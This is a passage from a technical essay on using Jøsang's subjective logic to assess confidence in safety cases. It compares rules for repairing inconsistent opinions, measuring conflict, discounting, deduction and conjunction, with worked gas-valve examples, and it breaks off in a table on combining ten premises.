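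Counter-evidence can raise disbelief only by reducing belief, uncertainty or both. Suppose a valve has closed in time in eight trials, giving (0.80, 0, 0.20), and is then too slow in the ninth. The counting formulas now give (0.73, 0.09, 0.18). About 0.07 of the new disbelief came from belief and 0.02 from uncertainty, because both shrink in the same proportion. If nobody has tested the valve, belief is zero, so new disbelief can come only from uncertainty.

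People who adjust an opinion by hand may prefer to leave belief unchanged and take all the added disbelief from uncertainty. For the same valve, that might give (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The limit permits this opinion, but it is wrong because it converts back into evidence of 16 successes and 2 failures. After seeing one failure, the assessor has in effect also added eight successes that were never observed.

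The limit also applies across claims. In *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang points out that belief in one of two mutually exclusive claims requires at least as much disbelief in the other. Beliefs in two claims that cannot both be true must therefore add up to at most 1. This matters for diagrams in which reviewers can draw counterclaims. Suppose a safety case assigns a belief of 0.8 to the claim "the hazard list is complete", and a reviewer adds the counterclaim "the list omits a hazard" with a belief of 0.4. Each figure is acceptable alone, but together they add up to 1.2 and break the limit. If the counterclaim were instead "the team that wrote the list was inexperienced", the same two beliefs would be allowed, because an inexperienced team can still produce a complete list.

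Asking for belief and disbelief in two separate questions is risky because the answers can add up to more than 1. Cyra and Górski instead use a scale of decision and confidence, on which b + d equals the stated confidence and so never exceeds 1. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* likewise asks experts for a decision and their confidence in it, and converts the answers into the masses of Dempster-Shafer theory. Experts can answer questions of this kind freely without breaking the limit.

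### An assessor who reports 0.8 and 0.4

An assessor can report belief of 0.8 and disbelief of 0.4 without being careless. Suppose the valve did well in a series of factory trials, but a maintenance team has reported slow closures on an older installation. The assessor might rate the support for the claim at 0.8, based on the trials, and the evidence against it at 0.4, based on the maintenance report. Each number is a sensible description of how strong that body of evidence is, but the two are not shares of a single total.

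An analyst who receives these figures could repair them in several ways:

| Repair | Opinion (b, d, u) | Projected probability at a = 0.5 | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both figures by 1.2 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0.67 | The 2:1 ratio is right, and nothing remains unknown |
| Reduce belief to 0.6 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.60 | The disbelief is right, and the assessor overstated belief |
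| Reduce disbelief to 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.80 | The belief is right, and the assessor overstated disbelief |
| Fuse (0.8, 0, 0.2) with (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.71, 0.12, 0.18) | 0.79 | The figures come from two independent bodies of evidence |

The projected probability ranges from 0.60 to 0.80 depending on the repair, so whoever chooses the repair may affect the result more than the assessor did. Software should not apply a repair without telling the user which one.

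Rescaling and both kinds of capping reduce uncertainty to zero, but nothing in the assessor's answers justifies this. Two figures that add up to more than 1 show that the answers are inconsistent, which gives little reason to think the assessor has no uncertainty about the valve.

The loss also affects later assessments. An opinion with no uncertainty corresponds to an infinite amount of evidence, so fusing it with an opinion from fifty new trials leaves it unchanged. Jøsang notes in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* that the rule cannot combine two opinions if neither has any uncertainty. A project that rescales its figures early may therefore be unable to update them with results from later tests.

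Capping belief is attractive in safety work because it gives the lowest probability in the table. However, the result depends entirely on the figure for disbelief. Even if better factory trials had led the assessor to report a belief of 1 instead of 0.8, the result would still be (0.6, 0.4, 0).

Fusion is the only repair in the table that preserves some uncertainty. It adds together the evidence equivalent to each opinion. At W = 2, the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2) is equivalent to eight favourable results, and (0, 0.4, 0.6) to one and a third unfavourable ones. Converting these totals back into an opinion gives (0.71, 0.12, 0.18).

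Disbelief has dropped from 0.4 to 0.12, which may surprise the assessor. It drops this far because the masses do not grow in proportion to the evidence. Reaching 0.8 takes six times as many results as reaching 0.4. An assessor should not accept this repair if they meant that the favourable evidence was about twice as strong, if they think both sources depend on the same test rig, or if they think a single slow closure would refute the claim.

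It is better to ask the assessor again how much uncertainty remains given the evidence. If the answer is 0.3, and the 2:1 ratio of belief to disbelief still seems right, the opinion is (0.47, 0.23, 0.30). Its projected probability is 0.62 at a = 0.5, lower than three of the four results in the table. If the analyst cannot reach the assessor, the analyst should at least record both original figures beside the repaired opinion.

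### Conflict that looks like certainty

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty share a fixed total, so strong evidence on both sides of a question leaves little uncertainty. Jøsang gives an example with the opinions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which might come from two inspectors who flatly disagree about a valve. Fusing them gives a belief and a disbelief of about 0.47 each and an uncertainty of about 0.05, half what either inspector reported. An assessor who reads low uncertainty as a sign that the question is settled would be badly misled.

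Wang and Singh (2007), in *Trust via Evidence Combination*, object that Jøsang's measure ignores conflict in the evidence. They study how software agents should decide whom to trust, and they treat certainty as 1 − u. In their example, Alice has dealt with Bob four times. They think it uncontroversial that she should be most certain about him if all four dealings went the same way, and least certain if two went well and two badly. Jøsang's formulas give her the same certainty in every case, which Wang and Singh put at 0.80 (corresponding to W = 1) and which is 0.67 at the usual W = 2.

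Their alternative starts from the curve f(p) over Bob's possible rates of good behaviour. If Alice knows nothing, the curve is flat with a height of 1. They define her certainty by how far the curve departs from that flat line:

c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp

The integral is the total area between the curve and the line. The parts above and below the line are always equal in area, so halving the total avoids counting the same departure twice. Wang and Singh then divide c between belief and disbelief in the ratio (r + 1) to (s + 1).

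| Good and bad results | Jøsang's opinion at W = 2 | Wang and Singh's certainty | Wang and Singh's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | (0.67, 0, 0.33) | 0.54 | (0.45, 0.09, 0.46) |
| 3 and 1 | (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) | 0.35 | (0.23, 0.12, 0.65) |
| 2 and 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.29 | (0.15, 0.15, 0.71) |

The new measure behaves as intended and also responds to surprises. A failure after four successes lowers certainty from 0.54 to about 0.41, whereas on Jøsang's formulas certainty still rises a little. Many engineers would find the drop more natural, since an unexpected failure often makes them feel they understand a system less well than they had thought.

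However, after four good results and no bad ones, the measure gives a disbelief of 0.09 even though no evidence counts against Bob. The added 1 in the ratio is a standard statistical correction for small samples, but here it puts part of Alice's ignorance into disbelief. Safety assessors who use three masses to keep ignorance and disbelief apart would lose some of that separation.

It also does not remove the original difficulty. Wang and Singh prove that if the proportion of good results stays the same, certainty rises with the amount of evidence and approaches 1. For the valve that was too slow in fifty of its hundred trials, their formula gives a certainty of about 0.76, compared with about 0.95 for a hundred successes in a row. Mixed evidence therefore lowers certainty, but enough of it still produces high certainty. This is reasonable if the certainty is about the valve's success rate,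 because a hundred trials show that the rate is near one half.

One of their own illustrations suggests that disagreement differs from lack of knowledge. They imagine a bin of N balls, of which at least m are white and at least n are black, and show that their measure gives a certainty of (m + n)/N. If somebody has identified the colours of four of ten balls, certainty is 0.4 whether all four are white or two are white and two are black. Certainty here is the share of balls whose colour is known, which is close to how Jøsang treats it.

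In 2018, Jøsang, Cho and Chen, in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, took up the problem by measuring lack of evidence and conflict separately. They do not try to rebut Wang and Singh, and in fact credit a later article by the pair with proposing a measure of conflict. Lack of evidence, or vacuity, is the ordinary uncertainty mass u. Conflict, which they call dissonance, is greatest when equal masses support incompatible possibilities. For a claim that is either true or false, their formula simplifies to:

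dissonance = 2 × the smaller of b and d

The opinion (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a dissonance of 1 and a vacuity of 0, while the vacuous opinion has a dissonance of 0 and a vacuity of 1. Alice's vacuity is 0.33 in every row of the table, but her dissonance rises from 0 when all the results are good to 0.67 when they are evenly split. Fusing the two inspectors' opinions leaves a vacuity of about 0.05 and a dissonance of about 0.95, so an assessor who looks at both figures will not mistake the inspectors' disagreement for agreement.

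I​n my​ view of the arithmetic, n​othing new has entered the opinion, since anyone can calculate dissonance from b and d.

Wang and Singh's objection is therefore a good reason not to use u alone as a measure of doubt, but it does not show that the three masses fail to record conflict.

Dissonance does not show the cause of the conflict. The opinion (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) can describe both a valve that fails half its trials and a valve on which a hundred equally trusted inspectors are evenly divided. The first valve is unreliable, and more trials will only confirm that. With the second, half the inspectors are wrong, and taking the valve apart might show which half. Jøsang and colleagues recognise that conflicting observations can come from faulty sensors, deception or a situation that really varies, and they leave the effect of dissonance on actual decisions for future work.

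### Letting the two sides exceed one

Some formalisms drop the limit. The best known is the four-valued logic that Nuel Belnap proposed in the 1970s for computers that receive information from several sources. A claim can be true, false, both or neither, where "both" means that at least one source has affirmed the claim and at least one has denied it. Graded versions replace the four values with two independent numbers between 0 and 1, one for support and one for opposition. The assessor's 0.8 and 0.4 are then acceptable without repair.

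If belief and disbelief sum to more than 1, they no longer determine a probability. The formula P = b + a·u still gives a figure, 0.7 when b = 0.8, u = −0.2 and the base rate a is 0.5, but raising the base rate would then lower the probability, which makes no sense. The two numbers also no longer correspond to trial counts, so an assessor can't check a judgement by asking how many successes would justify it.

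Argument by elimination is also invalid in Belnap's logic. From "the main brake or the backup will hold" and "the main brake will not hold", we would normally conclude that the backup will hold. But suppose sources have both affirmed and denied that the main brake will hold, and have only denied that the backup will. The first premise then counts as true because of the affirmation, and the second because of the denial, but the conclusion counts as false.

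A less drastic option keeps the total of 1 but adds a fourth mass for contradiction. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets objects that grouping several interpretations of belief functions under the name Dempster-Shafer theory hides their differences. In his own version, the transferable belief model, combining two sources can leave mass on the empty set, meaning on no possibility. Combining the factory trials and the maintenance report this way gives a belief of 0.48, a disbelief of 0.08, an uncertainty of 0.12 and a contradiction of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

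Dividing the first three masses by their total, 0.68, gives (0.71, 0.12, 0.18), the same opinion as fusion. Someone who sees only the fused opinion cannot tell that nearly a third of the combined mass was assigned to contradiction. The fourth mass is therefore worth recording when two sources disagree, even if the assessor then removes it to obtain a probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single attribute or measurement can capture confidence in an assurance case. They would assess the positive case, the negative case and the residual doubts as separate perspectives. An assessor can then describe strong evidence on both sides, because the assessments don't have to add up to a particular total, but must decide how much weight to give each without a common scale.

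## Passing an opinion from one premise to one conclusion

An elementary step has one premise and one conclusion. In a GSN diagram it is a single link, for example from a test report to the goal it supports. Suppose the premise is "the emergency valve will close within two seconds" and the conclusion is "the plant can cut off its gas supply in an emergency". The assessor has an opinion about the premise and wants to derive from it an opinion about the conclusion.

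### When the opinion can pass unchanged

The easiest rule is to copy the premise's opinion to the conclusion. If the opinion about the valve is (0.8, 0.2, 0), the opinion about the plant is also (0.8, 0.2, 0). This is correct only if the two claims are true in exactly the same circumstances, which here means that the gas stops whenever the valve closes in time, and only then.

Copying therefore relies on two conditionals, "if the premise is true, so is the conclusion" and "if the premise is false, so is the conclusion". Under the community standard's interpretation, a GSN link represents only the first. Even an assessor who fully accepts the link can therefore justify copying the belief but not the disbelief.

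The first conditional is seldom certain either. The valve might close on time but still leak, or an old pipe might bypass it. Copying the premise's opinion to the conclusion is reasonable when the conclusion only rewords the premise, but few steps in a safety argument do only that.

### Discounting

Discounting weakens an opinion according to how far the assessor trusts the warrant. If w is the belief in the warrant and the premise has the opinion (b, d, u), the conclusion gets:

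belief = w·b

disbelief = w·d

uncertainty = 1 − w·(b + d)

With w = 0.9, the opinion (0.8, 0.2, 0) becomes (0.72, 0.18, 0.10). Belief and disbelief shrink in the same proportion, and the total amount removed from them is added to uncertainty.

Jøsang defined this rule for advice from other people, and noted that it is equivalent to a discounting rule of Shafer's. In his example, three witnesses give a judge the same opinion about a claim, (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the judge has her own opinion about each witness's reliability. She trusts one witness, with an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1), so her opinion about the claim from that testimony is (0.81, 0, 0.19). She distrusts another, with an opinion of (0, 0.9, 0.1), and gets the vacuous opinion. She knows little about the third, with an opinion of (0.1, 0, 0.9), and gets (0.09, 0, 0.91).

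The judge ignores the distrusted witness's testimony that the claim is true, rather than taking it as evidence that the claim is false. Jøsang acknowledges that discounting can be interpreted in different ways, and that the main difficulty is how to handle a disbelieved adviser. He chose to treat such an adviser as someone who does not know the answer.

In *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) require total disbelief in the context to produce total disbelief in the message, and total uncertainty to produce total uncertainty. Discounting, by contrast, gives the vacuous opinion in both cases. Their example is a military analyst who receives data from a sensor. If the sensor usually fails after sandstorms and there has just been one, the analyst has a strong reason to think the data are wrong. If the enemy controls the area and might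 be deceiving the sensor, the analyst does not know whether to trust the data.

This rule makes sense for deciding whether to use the data, but it is too strong for a safety claim. A broken gauge that reads "pressure normal" does not show that the pressure is abnormal. When a warrant fails, the premise gives the conclusion no support, which is the result that discounting produces.

Cerutti and colleagues point out, however, that discounting does not distinguish disbelief in the warrant from uncertainty about it. The formulas use only the belief in the warrant, so the warrant opinions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have the same effect. The first may mean that reviewers found a real defeater, and the second may mean that they have not finished looking. Anyone who reads only the conclusion's opinion cannot tell which case applies.

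A more serious limitation of discounting in arguments is that it has no input for how a premise and a conclusion are related. A table in *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty* (Jøsang, 2007) pairs discounting with transitivity, as when Alice trusts Bob's judgement of a mechanic and so comes to trust the mechanic, and pairs conditional inference with a different operation, deduction. An adviser's belief that a claim is false is directly an opinion about that claim, but when an assessor believes a premise is false, the effect on the conclusion depends on how the two are related.

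### Deduction from two conditional opinions

Deduction asks the assessor for an opinion about the conclusion on the supposition that the premise is true, and another on the supposition that it is false. In ordinary probability the calculation is a weighted average:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) · P(conclusion if premise true) + P(premise false) · P(conclusion if premise false)

In *Conditional Deduction Under Uncertainty*, Jøsang, Pope and Daniel (2005) extended this to opinions. Their method also generalises modus ponens, the logical rule for inferring "C" from "if P then C" and "P".

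Let the premise again have the opinion (b, d, u), with base rate a. Write (b₁, d₁, u₁) for the conditional opinion when the premise is true and (b₀, d₀, u₀) for the one when it is false. If the premise has no uncertainty, each mass of the conclusion is just a weighted average:

belief = b·b₁ + d·b₀

disbelief = b·d₁ + d·d₀

uncertainty = b·u₁ + d·u₀

The opinion on the premise is again (0.8, 0.2, 0), and a true premise gives the conclusion the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). If this valve is the plant's only means of stopping the gas, a false premise refutes the conclusion, so the conditional opinion for a false premise is (0, 1, 0) and the result is (0.72, 0.20, 0.08). If the assessor has no idea what would happen without the valve, that conditional opinion is (0, 0, 1) and the result is (0.72, 0, 0.28).

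Dividing a premise's uncertainty between "true" and "false" according to the base rate can hide a lack of evidence. For a valve that nobody has tested, with a = 0.5, this method would average the two conditional opinions. If those are (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0), the resulting opinion about the plant would be (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), which looks like plentiful evidence both for and against, though there is none.

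Deduction therefore applies a correction, K, which moves mass from belief and disbelief to uncertainty. If the conclusion's base rate is c, the full formulas are:

belief = b·b₁ + d·b₀ + u·(a·b₁ + (1 − a)·b₀) − c·K

disbelief = b·d₁ + d·d₀ + u·(a·d₁ + (1 − a)·d₀) − (1 − c)·K

uncertainty = b·u₁ + d·u₀ + u·(a·u₁ + (1 − a)·u₀) + K

The correction leaves the projected probability alone, because belief loses c·K and the extra uncertainty adds c·K back. It makes uncertainty as large as possible on one condition: a vacuous premise must not give the conclusion less belief, or less disbelief, than both conditional opinions do. In the usual case, where a true premise gives at least as much belief as a false one and no more disbelief, this means:

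K = u × the smaller of a·(b₁ − b₀)/c and (1 − a)·(d₀ − d₁)/(1 − c)

For the untested valve, with both base rates at 0.5, K is 0.9 and the opinion about the plant is (0, 0.05, 0.95) instead of (0.45, 0.50, 0.05).

The formulas also agree with a calculation published by Herd and colleagues, which starts from a premise of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and conditional opinions of (0.95, 0, 0.05) and (0, 1, 0). The uncorrected sums are about (0.81, 0.15, 0.04). K is about 0.10, and moving half of it from belief and half from disbelief to uncertainty gives their result, (0.76, 0.10, 0.14).

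### The triangle inside the triangle

Jøsang illustrates deduction geometrically in his 2016 tutorial. The conditional opinions define a smaller triangle inside the conclusion's opinion triangle. Its corners are the opinions the conclusion gets when the premise is certainly true, when it is certainly false, and when the opinion on it is vacuous. The conclusion's opinion has the same relative position in this smaller triangle as the premise's opinion has in its own triangle.

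If a false premise refutes the conclusion, the corners are (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.05, 0.95). The small triangle nearly fills the large one, so almost any opinion about the plant is possible. If a false premise leaves the conclusion open, all three corners lie on the edge where disbelief is zero. The small triangle then forms a line, and even complete disbelief in the premise produces no disbelief in the conclusion.

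When the two conditional opinions are identical, the triangle shrinks to a point and the premise makes no difference. Jøsang and colleagues say that deduction is meaningful only if the premise is relevant to the conclusion, and that their method can measure this relevance.

Discounting can be pictured in the same way, as shrinking the triangle towards the uncertainty corner, which stays fixed. When the premise and conclusion have the same base rate, discounting at w = 0.9 gives the same result as deduction with (0.9, 0, 0.1) for a true premise and (0, 0.9, 0.1) for a false one. An assessor who discounts therefore assumes that a false premise counts against the conclusion as strongly as a true one counts for it. Many assessors would probably reject that assumption if asked about it.

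The table compares the rules, with every base rate at 0.5.

| Rule | Conclusion from (0.8, 0.2, 0) | Projected probability | Conclusion from an untested premise, (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | (0.80, 0.20, 0) | 0.80 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Discounting at w = 0.9 | (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) | 0.77 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Deduction, false premise refutes | (0.72, 0.20, 0.08) | 0.76 | (0, 0.05, 0.95) |
| Deduction, false premise leaves open | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | 0.86 | (0.45, 0, 0.55) |

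### When disbelief travels upward

Discounting and both versions of deduction give a belief of 0.72 in the conclusion, but they differ in what happens to the 0.2 of disbelief in the premise. All of it becomes disbelief in the conclusion if the premise is necessary for the conclusion, and it becomes uncertainty if the assessor cannot say what follows from a false premise.

Most plants have more than one safeguard. If the emergency valve fails its test but a second valve upstream works, the plant can still cut off the gas. The argument "if the valve closes, the gas stops; the valve does not close; so the gas does not stop" is therefore invalid, a fallacy called denying the antecedent. Copying and discounting both lead to this fallacy because they always turn disbelief in the premise into disbelief in the conclusion.

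Deduction also covers intermediate cases. Suppose operators can close a manual valve if the automatic one fails, and the assessor, who trusts this moderately, gives the conclusion an opinion of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) when the premise is false. The deduced opinion of the conclusion is then (0.82, 0.04, 0.14). Its belief is slightly higher than the belief in the premise, which is reasonable because there are two ways to stop the gas. With discounting, belief in the conclusion can never exceed belief in the premise.

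Whether a premise is necessary also depends on how the conclusion is worded. If one valve fails, "the plant has two working shut-off valves" is false, but "the plant can cut off its gas supply" may still be true. The same test report may therefore require different conditional opinions in two branches of one argument tree.

### An objection from probability

There is a good objection to the claim that a false premise leaves the conclusion entirely open. In probability theory, if learning that a premise is true would make the conclusion more probable, learning that it is false must make the conclusion less probable. The conclusion's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities in the two cases, so if one is above the average, the other must be below it.

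If the premise is false, how far the conclusion's probability falls depends on what else supports the conclusion. Suppose the premise has a probability of 0.5 and its truth would raise the conclusion's probability to 0.95. If that probability started at 0.9 because the plant has other safeguards, a false premise lowers it only to 0.85. If it started at 0.5, a false premise lowers it to 0.05. Denying the antecedent is therefore invalid as a proof, but a failed test is still evidence against the conclusion, and may be strong evidence.

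Deduction with the conditional opinion (0, 0, 1) violates this. If the opinion on the premise is (0.2, 0.8, 0), meaning that the valve probably does not work, the opinion on the conclusion is (0.18, 0, 0.82), which projects to a probability of 0.59 at a base rate of 0.5. The assessor has learned that the valve is probably defective, yet now gives the conclusion about the plant a higher probability than the 0.5 it had before any evidence.

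The last column of the table shows a related problem: a premise with no evidence for or against it still yields a belief of 0.45 in the conclusion. This belief comes from the premise's base rate of 0.5, which deduction treats as an even chance that the valve works. The correction K cannot remove it, because there is no disbelief to move along with the belief. Lowering the premise's base rate to 0.1 reduces the belief in the conclusion to 0.09.

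In his tutorial, Jøsang calculates the conclusion's base rate from the premise's base rate and the conditionals, instead of letting the assessor choose it. This works well when a false premise refutes the conclusion. The calculated base rate is then about 0.47, and an untested premise gives exactly (0, 0, 1), without the stray 0.05 of disbelief. But when a false premise leaves the conclusion open, the only base rate consistent with the calculation is 1. Every opinion without disbelief then has a projected probability of 1, which would be absurd in a safety case.

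I would not infer from this that assessors should avoid the conditional opinion (0, 0, 1).

A vacuous opinion on the conclusion given a false premise accurately records that nobody has studied that case. It is a mistake to read a projected probability from this opinion using a default base rate. It is sensible to test each step with a vacuous premise before using the step. If the resulting conclusion is far from vacuous, the base rates are adding belief or disbelief that the evidence doesn't support.

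The uncertainty that deduction gives is also not a reliable measure of spread. Suppose both conditional opinions are (0.9, 0, 0.1), each based on its own 18 successful trials, and the premise is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Deduction gives (0.9, 0, 0.1), as if there had been only one set of trials, but averaging two independent estimates halves the variance, the usual measure of spread. The standard operator therefore errs on the cautious side in this example. An assessor who needs an accurate spread should use a method designed to give one, such as the alternative operators developed by Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues, which set the uncertainty to match the variance of the conclusion's distribution.

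### Eliciting the opinion for a false premise

Discounting requires one number for the warrant, whereas deduction requires the base rates and two opinions about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. Each opinion has two masses to choose. The opinion for a true premise is usually easier to give, because it concerns the system working as its designers intended. To give the opinion for a false premise, an expert has to suppose that something the project has tried hard to establish is false.

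The assessor cannot calculate the conditional opinions from opinions already in the tree, so somebody has to supply them separately. In ordinary probability, a conditional probability is the probability that both claims are true divided by the probability of the premise. Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues point out in *Subjective Networks* that subjective logic has no such relation for opinions.

Data may exist for only one of the two conditional opinions. Ivanovska and colleagues discuss a model of type 2 diabetes in which these opinions describe risk factors in people with and without the disease. They suggest giving the opinions about people with diabetes more uncertainty, because the figures for people without it probably come from much larger samples. Safety projects are likely to have the same imbalance. For example, a plant may have years of records from when its valves worked and almost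 none from when they did not.

A premise can also be false in very different ways. "The valve closes within two seconds" is false if the valve takes 2.1 seconds and also if it has rusted open, but the gas stops almost on time in the first case and not at all in the second. One conditional opinion has to cover both cases, so the expert must judge which kind of failure is more likely. If the two cases would lead to very different opinions about the conclusion, it is better to rewrite the premise, for example by separating "the valve closes" from "it closes within two seconds".

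The expert's answer usually depends on the other safeguards, so they can be counted twice. If the expert gives a belief of 0.5 because of the manual valve, and the manual valve also has its own branch in the tree, the same evidence enters the calculation in two places. The expert should say which safeguards the answer assumes. The opposite mistake is to treat the safeguards as unrelated. If the automatic valve failed because of poor maintenance, the same team may have neglected the manual valve, so that valve's past record could overstate its reliability.

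Herd and colleagues recommend high disbelief where data are scarce. This is a cautious default that assessors can apply consistently, but it treats nearly every premise as necessary. In a plant with several safeguards, one failed test would count as strong evidence that the whole system is unsafe. Managers might then spend money on replacing a valve when they could have learned more by testing the backup. For expert judgement, Herd and colleagues cite Pope and Jøsang's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, which describes a method for intelligence analysts, who also have to fill gaps in their knowledge with judgement. Verbal categories make it easier to record an answer, but the expert still has to imagine the case in which the premise is false.

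This opinion does not always matter much. If the premise is (0.98, 0.02, 0), the conclusion is (0.88, 0.02, 0.10) when a false premise refutes it and (0.88, 0, 0.12) when a false premise leaves it open. At a base rate of 0.5, the projected probabilities are 0.93 and 0.94. For an untested premise, the same choice decides whether belief in the conclusion is 0 or 0.45. Assessors with limited time should therefore start with the premises that have substantial disbelief or uncertainty when asking what follows if a premise is false.

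## Combining premises that must all be true

In a conjunctive step, the conclusion depends on every premise being true. Suppose a gas plant can shut off its supply automatically only if a gas detector raises the alarm and the emergency valve then closes within two seconds. An assessor has an opinion about whether each device will work and wants an opinion about whether both will.

That opinion is about the premises taken together, but the warrant may still be doubtful, for instance because an old pipe bypasses the valve. Herd and colleagues therefore combine the premises first, then apply deduction once to the result, as in an elementary step.

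### The nine combinations

Write (b₁, d₁, u₁) for the opinion about the detector and (b₂, d₂, u₂) for the opinion about the valve. Each opinion has three masses, so there are nine ways to pair a mass from one with a mass from the other. Jøsang gives each pair the product of its two masses. If the detector has (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the valve has (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the products are:

| | Valve: belief 0.6 | Valve: disbelief 0.3 | Valve: uncertainty 0.1 |
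|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: belief 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Detector: disbelief 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Detector: uncertainty 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the top left cell supports the claim that both devices work. The five cells in the disbelief row or the disbelief column count against it, because one broken device makes the claim false. These cells add up to 0.37. In the remaining three cells, which add up to 0.15, the assessor is uncertain about at least one device and disbelieves neither.

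In general:

b = b₁·b₂

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁·d₂

u = b₁·u₂ + u₁·b₂ + u₁·u₂

The subtraction in the formula for d prevents the middle cell from counting twice. The combined opinion in the example is (0.48, 0.37, 0.15).

The same table shows that belief and disbelief can never add up to more than 1. The nine cells sum to (b₁ + d₁ + u₁)·(b₂ + d₂ + u₂) = 1 × 1 = 1, no cell is negative, and each counts towards exactly one of the three masses.

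The rule multiplies the lower ends of the intervals from belief to plausibility together, and does the same with the upper ends. The detector's interval runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and the valve's from 0.6 to 0.7, so the interval for both being true runs from 0.48 to 0.63.

Strong disbelief in one premise is enough to produce strong disbelief in the conclusion. Jøsang gives the example of an industrial process that depends on two subprocesses, with opinions of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The combined opinion is (0.08, 0.82, 0.10), which is almost the same as the opinion on the bad subprocess alone.

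The combined opinion still needs a base rate. Jøsang chooses the one that makes the projected probabilities multiply, as the probabilities of independent events do. At a = 0.5, the projected probability is 0.85 for the detector and 0.65 for the valve, so the combined opinion should have a projected probability of 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.5525. This requires a base rate of (0.5525 − 0.48)/0.15, or about 0.48.

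### The later rule

That base rate of 0.48 is odd, because a base rate is supposed to be the probability before any evidence. Two true-or-false claims have four possible combinations, and both claims are true in only one of them. If each claim has a base rate of 0.5, the base rate for both being true should be 0.25. Under the original rule, this base rate depends on the masses, and therefore on the evidence.

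Jøsang and McAnally (2005), in *Multiplication and comultiplication of beliefs*, replaced the rule with one usually called binomial multiplication. It sets the combined base rate to a₁·a₂ and keeps both the disbelief and the projected probability of the original rule. With those three numbers fixed, only one split between belief and uncertainty is possible:

b = b₁·b₂ + [a₂·(1 − a₁)·b₁·u₂ + a₁·(1 − a₂)·u₁·b₂] / (1 − a₁·a₂)

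d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁·d₂

u = 1 − b − d

The fraction in the first line is mass that the original rule leaves in uncertainty. It comes from the two cells where the assessor believes in one device and is uncertain about the other. When both base rates are 0.5, a third of each cell moves into belief, which in the example is a third of 0.08 + 0.06, or about 0.05. The rule never moves more than a whole cell, so belief and disbelief still cannot add up to more than 1.

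| | Original rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Disbelief | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Base rate | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Projected probability | 0.5525 | 0.5525 |

Besides giving a more sensible base rate, the later rule comes closer here to the standard deviation of the exact product. The opinion about the detector is equivalent to 16 successes and 2 failures, and the opinion about the valve to 12 successes and 6 failures. Multiplying the two success rates as independent random quantities gives a product with a standard deviation of 0.102. The beta curve that matches the later rule's opinion has a standard deviation of 0.110, compared with 0.131 for the original rule. Jøsang acknowledges that the later rule only approximates the exact product but says that the error is always small.

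The later rule works less well when nobody has examined one of the premises. Suppose the detector certainly works, (1, 0, 0), and nobody has tested the valve, (0, 0, 1). Both devices then work if and only if the valve does, so the combined opinion should equal the opinion about the valve, as it does under the original rule. At base rates of 0.5, the later rule gives (0.33, 0, 0.67). One successful trial of the valve would justify a belief of 0.33, but there has been no trial. With the detector back at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the later rule still gives a belief of 0.27 that both devices work.

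An assessor can avoid the problem in the extreme case by giving the certain premise a base rate of 1, but few will think to do this. In a safety argument, I think the original rule better measures how far evidence supports all the premises, because the combined belief stays at zero until there is some belief in every premise. The later rule is preferable when someone needs a probability distribution and every premise has a reasonable amount of evidence.

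### Why a report must name the rule

A project that requires a belief of at least 0.5 would accept the two devices under the later rule and reject them under the original one, on the same evidence. The rules are hard to tell apart by name, since both multiply masses and both correspond to a logical "and".

Herd and colleagues' worked example illustrates how much the choice of rule can matter. The top goal needs two subgoals, with opinions of (0.82, 0, 0.18) and (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), and the warrant's opinion for true premises is (0.95, 0, 0.05). They report a belief of 0.74 in the top goal. Their term, binomial multiplication, refers to the later rule, which reproduces this figure. The original rule would have given 0.66.

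Other versions of the calculation involve the same kind of choice. In *Multiplication of Multinomial Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang and O'Hara (2010) combine one sensor's opinion about the sex of an egg with another sensor's opinion about its genetic mutation. The combined uncertainty is 0.02 or 0.09, depending on how they reassign the mass in the partly uncertain cells. They recommend the method that gives 0.09 because it preserves the most uncertainty. By that standard, the original conjunction rule would also be the safer choice, but its extra uncertainty comes with a base rate that shifts with the evidence.

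A report should also give the combined base rate. A reader who assumes the usual 0.5 would project the later rule's opinion to 0.58 instead of 0.55. The error is much larger for premises with little evidence. Ten untested claims with base rates of 0.5 have a combined base rate of about 0.001, so resetting it to 0.5 overstates the probability that all ten are true by a factor of about five hundred.

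Combining premises also increases the stray disbelief that a default base rate can produce in an elementary step. Two untested premises have a combined base rate of 0.25. With conditional opinions of (0.95, 0, 0.05) and (0, 1, 0), and the conclusion's base rate left at 0.5, deduction gives (0, 0.51, 0.49). As before, calculating the conclusion's base rate from the premises and the conditionals fixes this.

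### Ten strong premises

Small doubts about individual premises add up quickly. The table starts from claims that each have the opinion (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) and a base rate of 0.5. Some rows do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Number of claims | Original rule | Later rule | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) | 0.97 |
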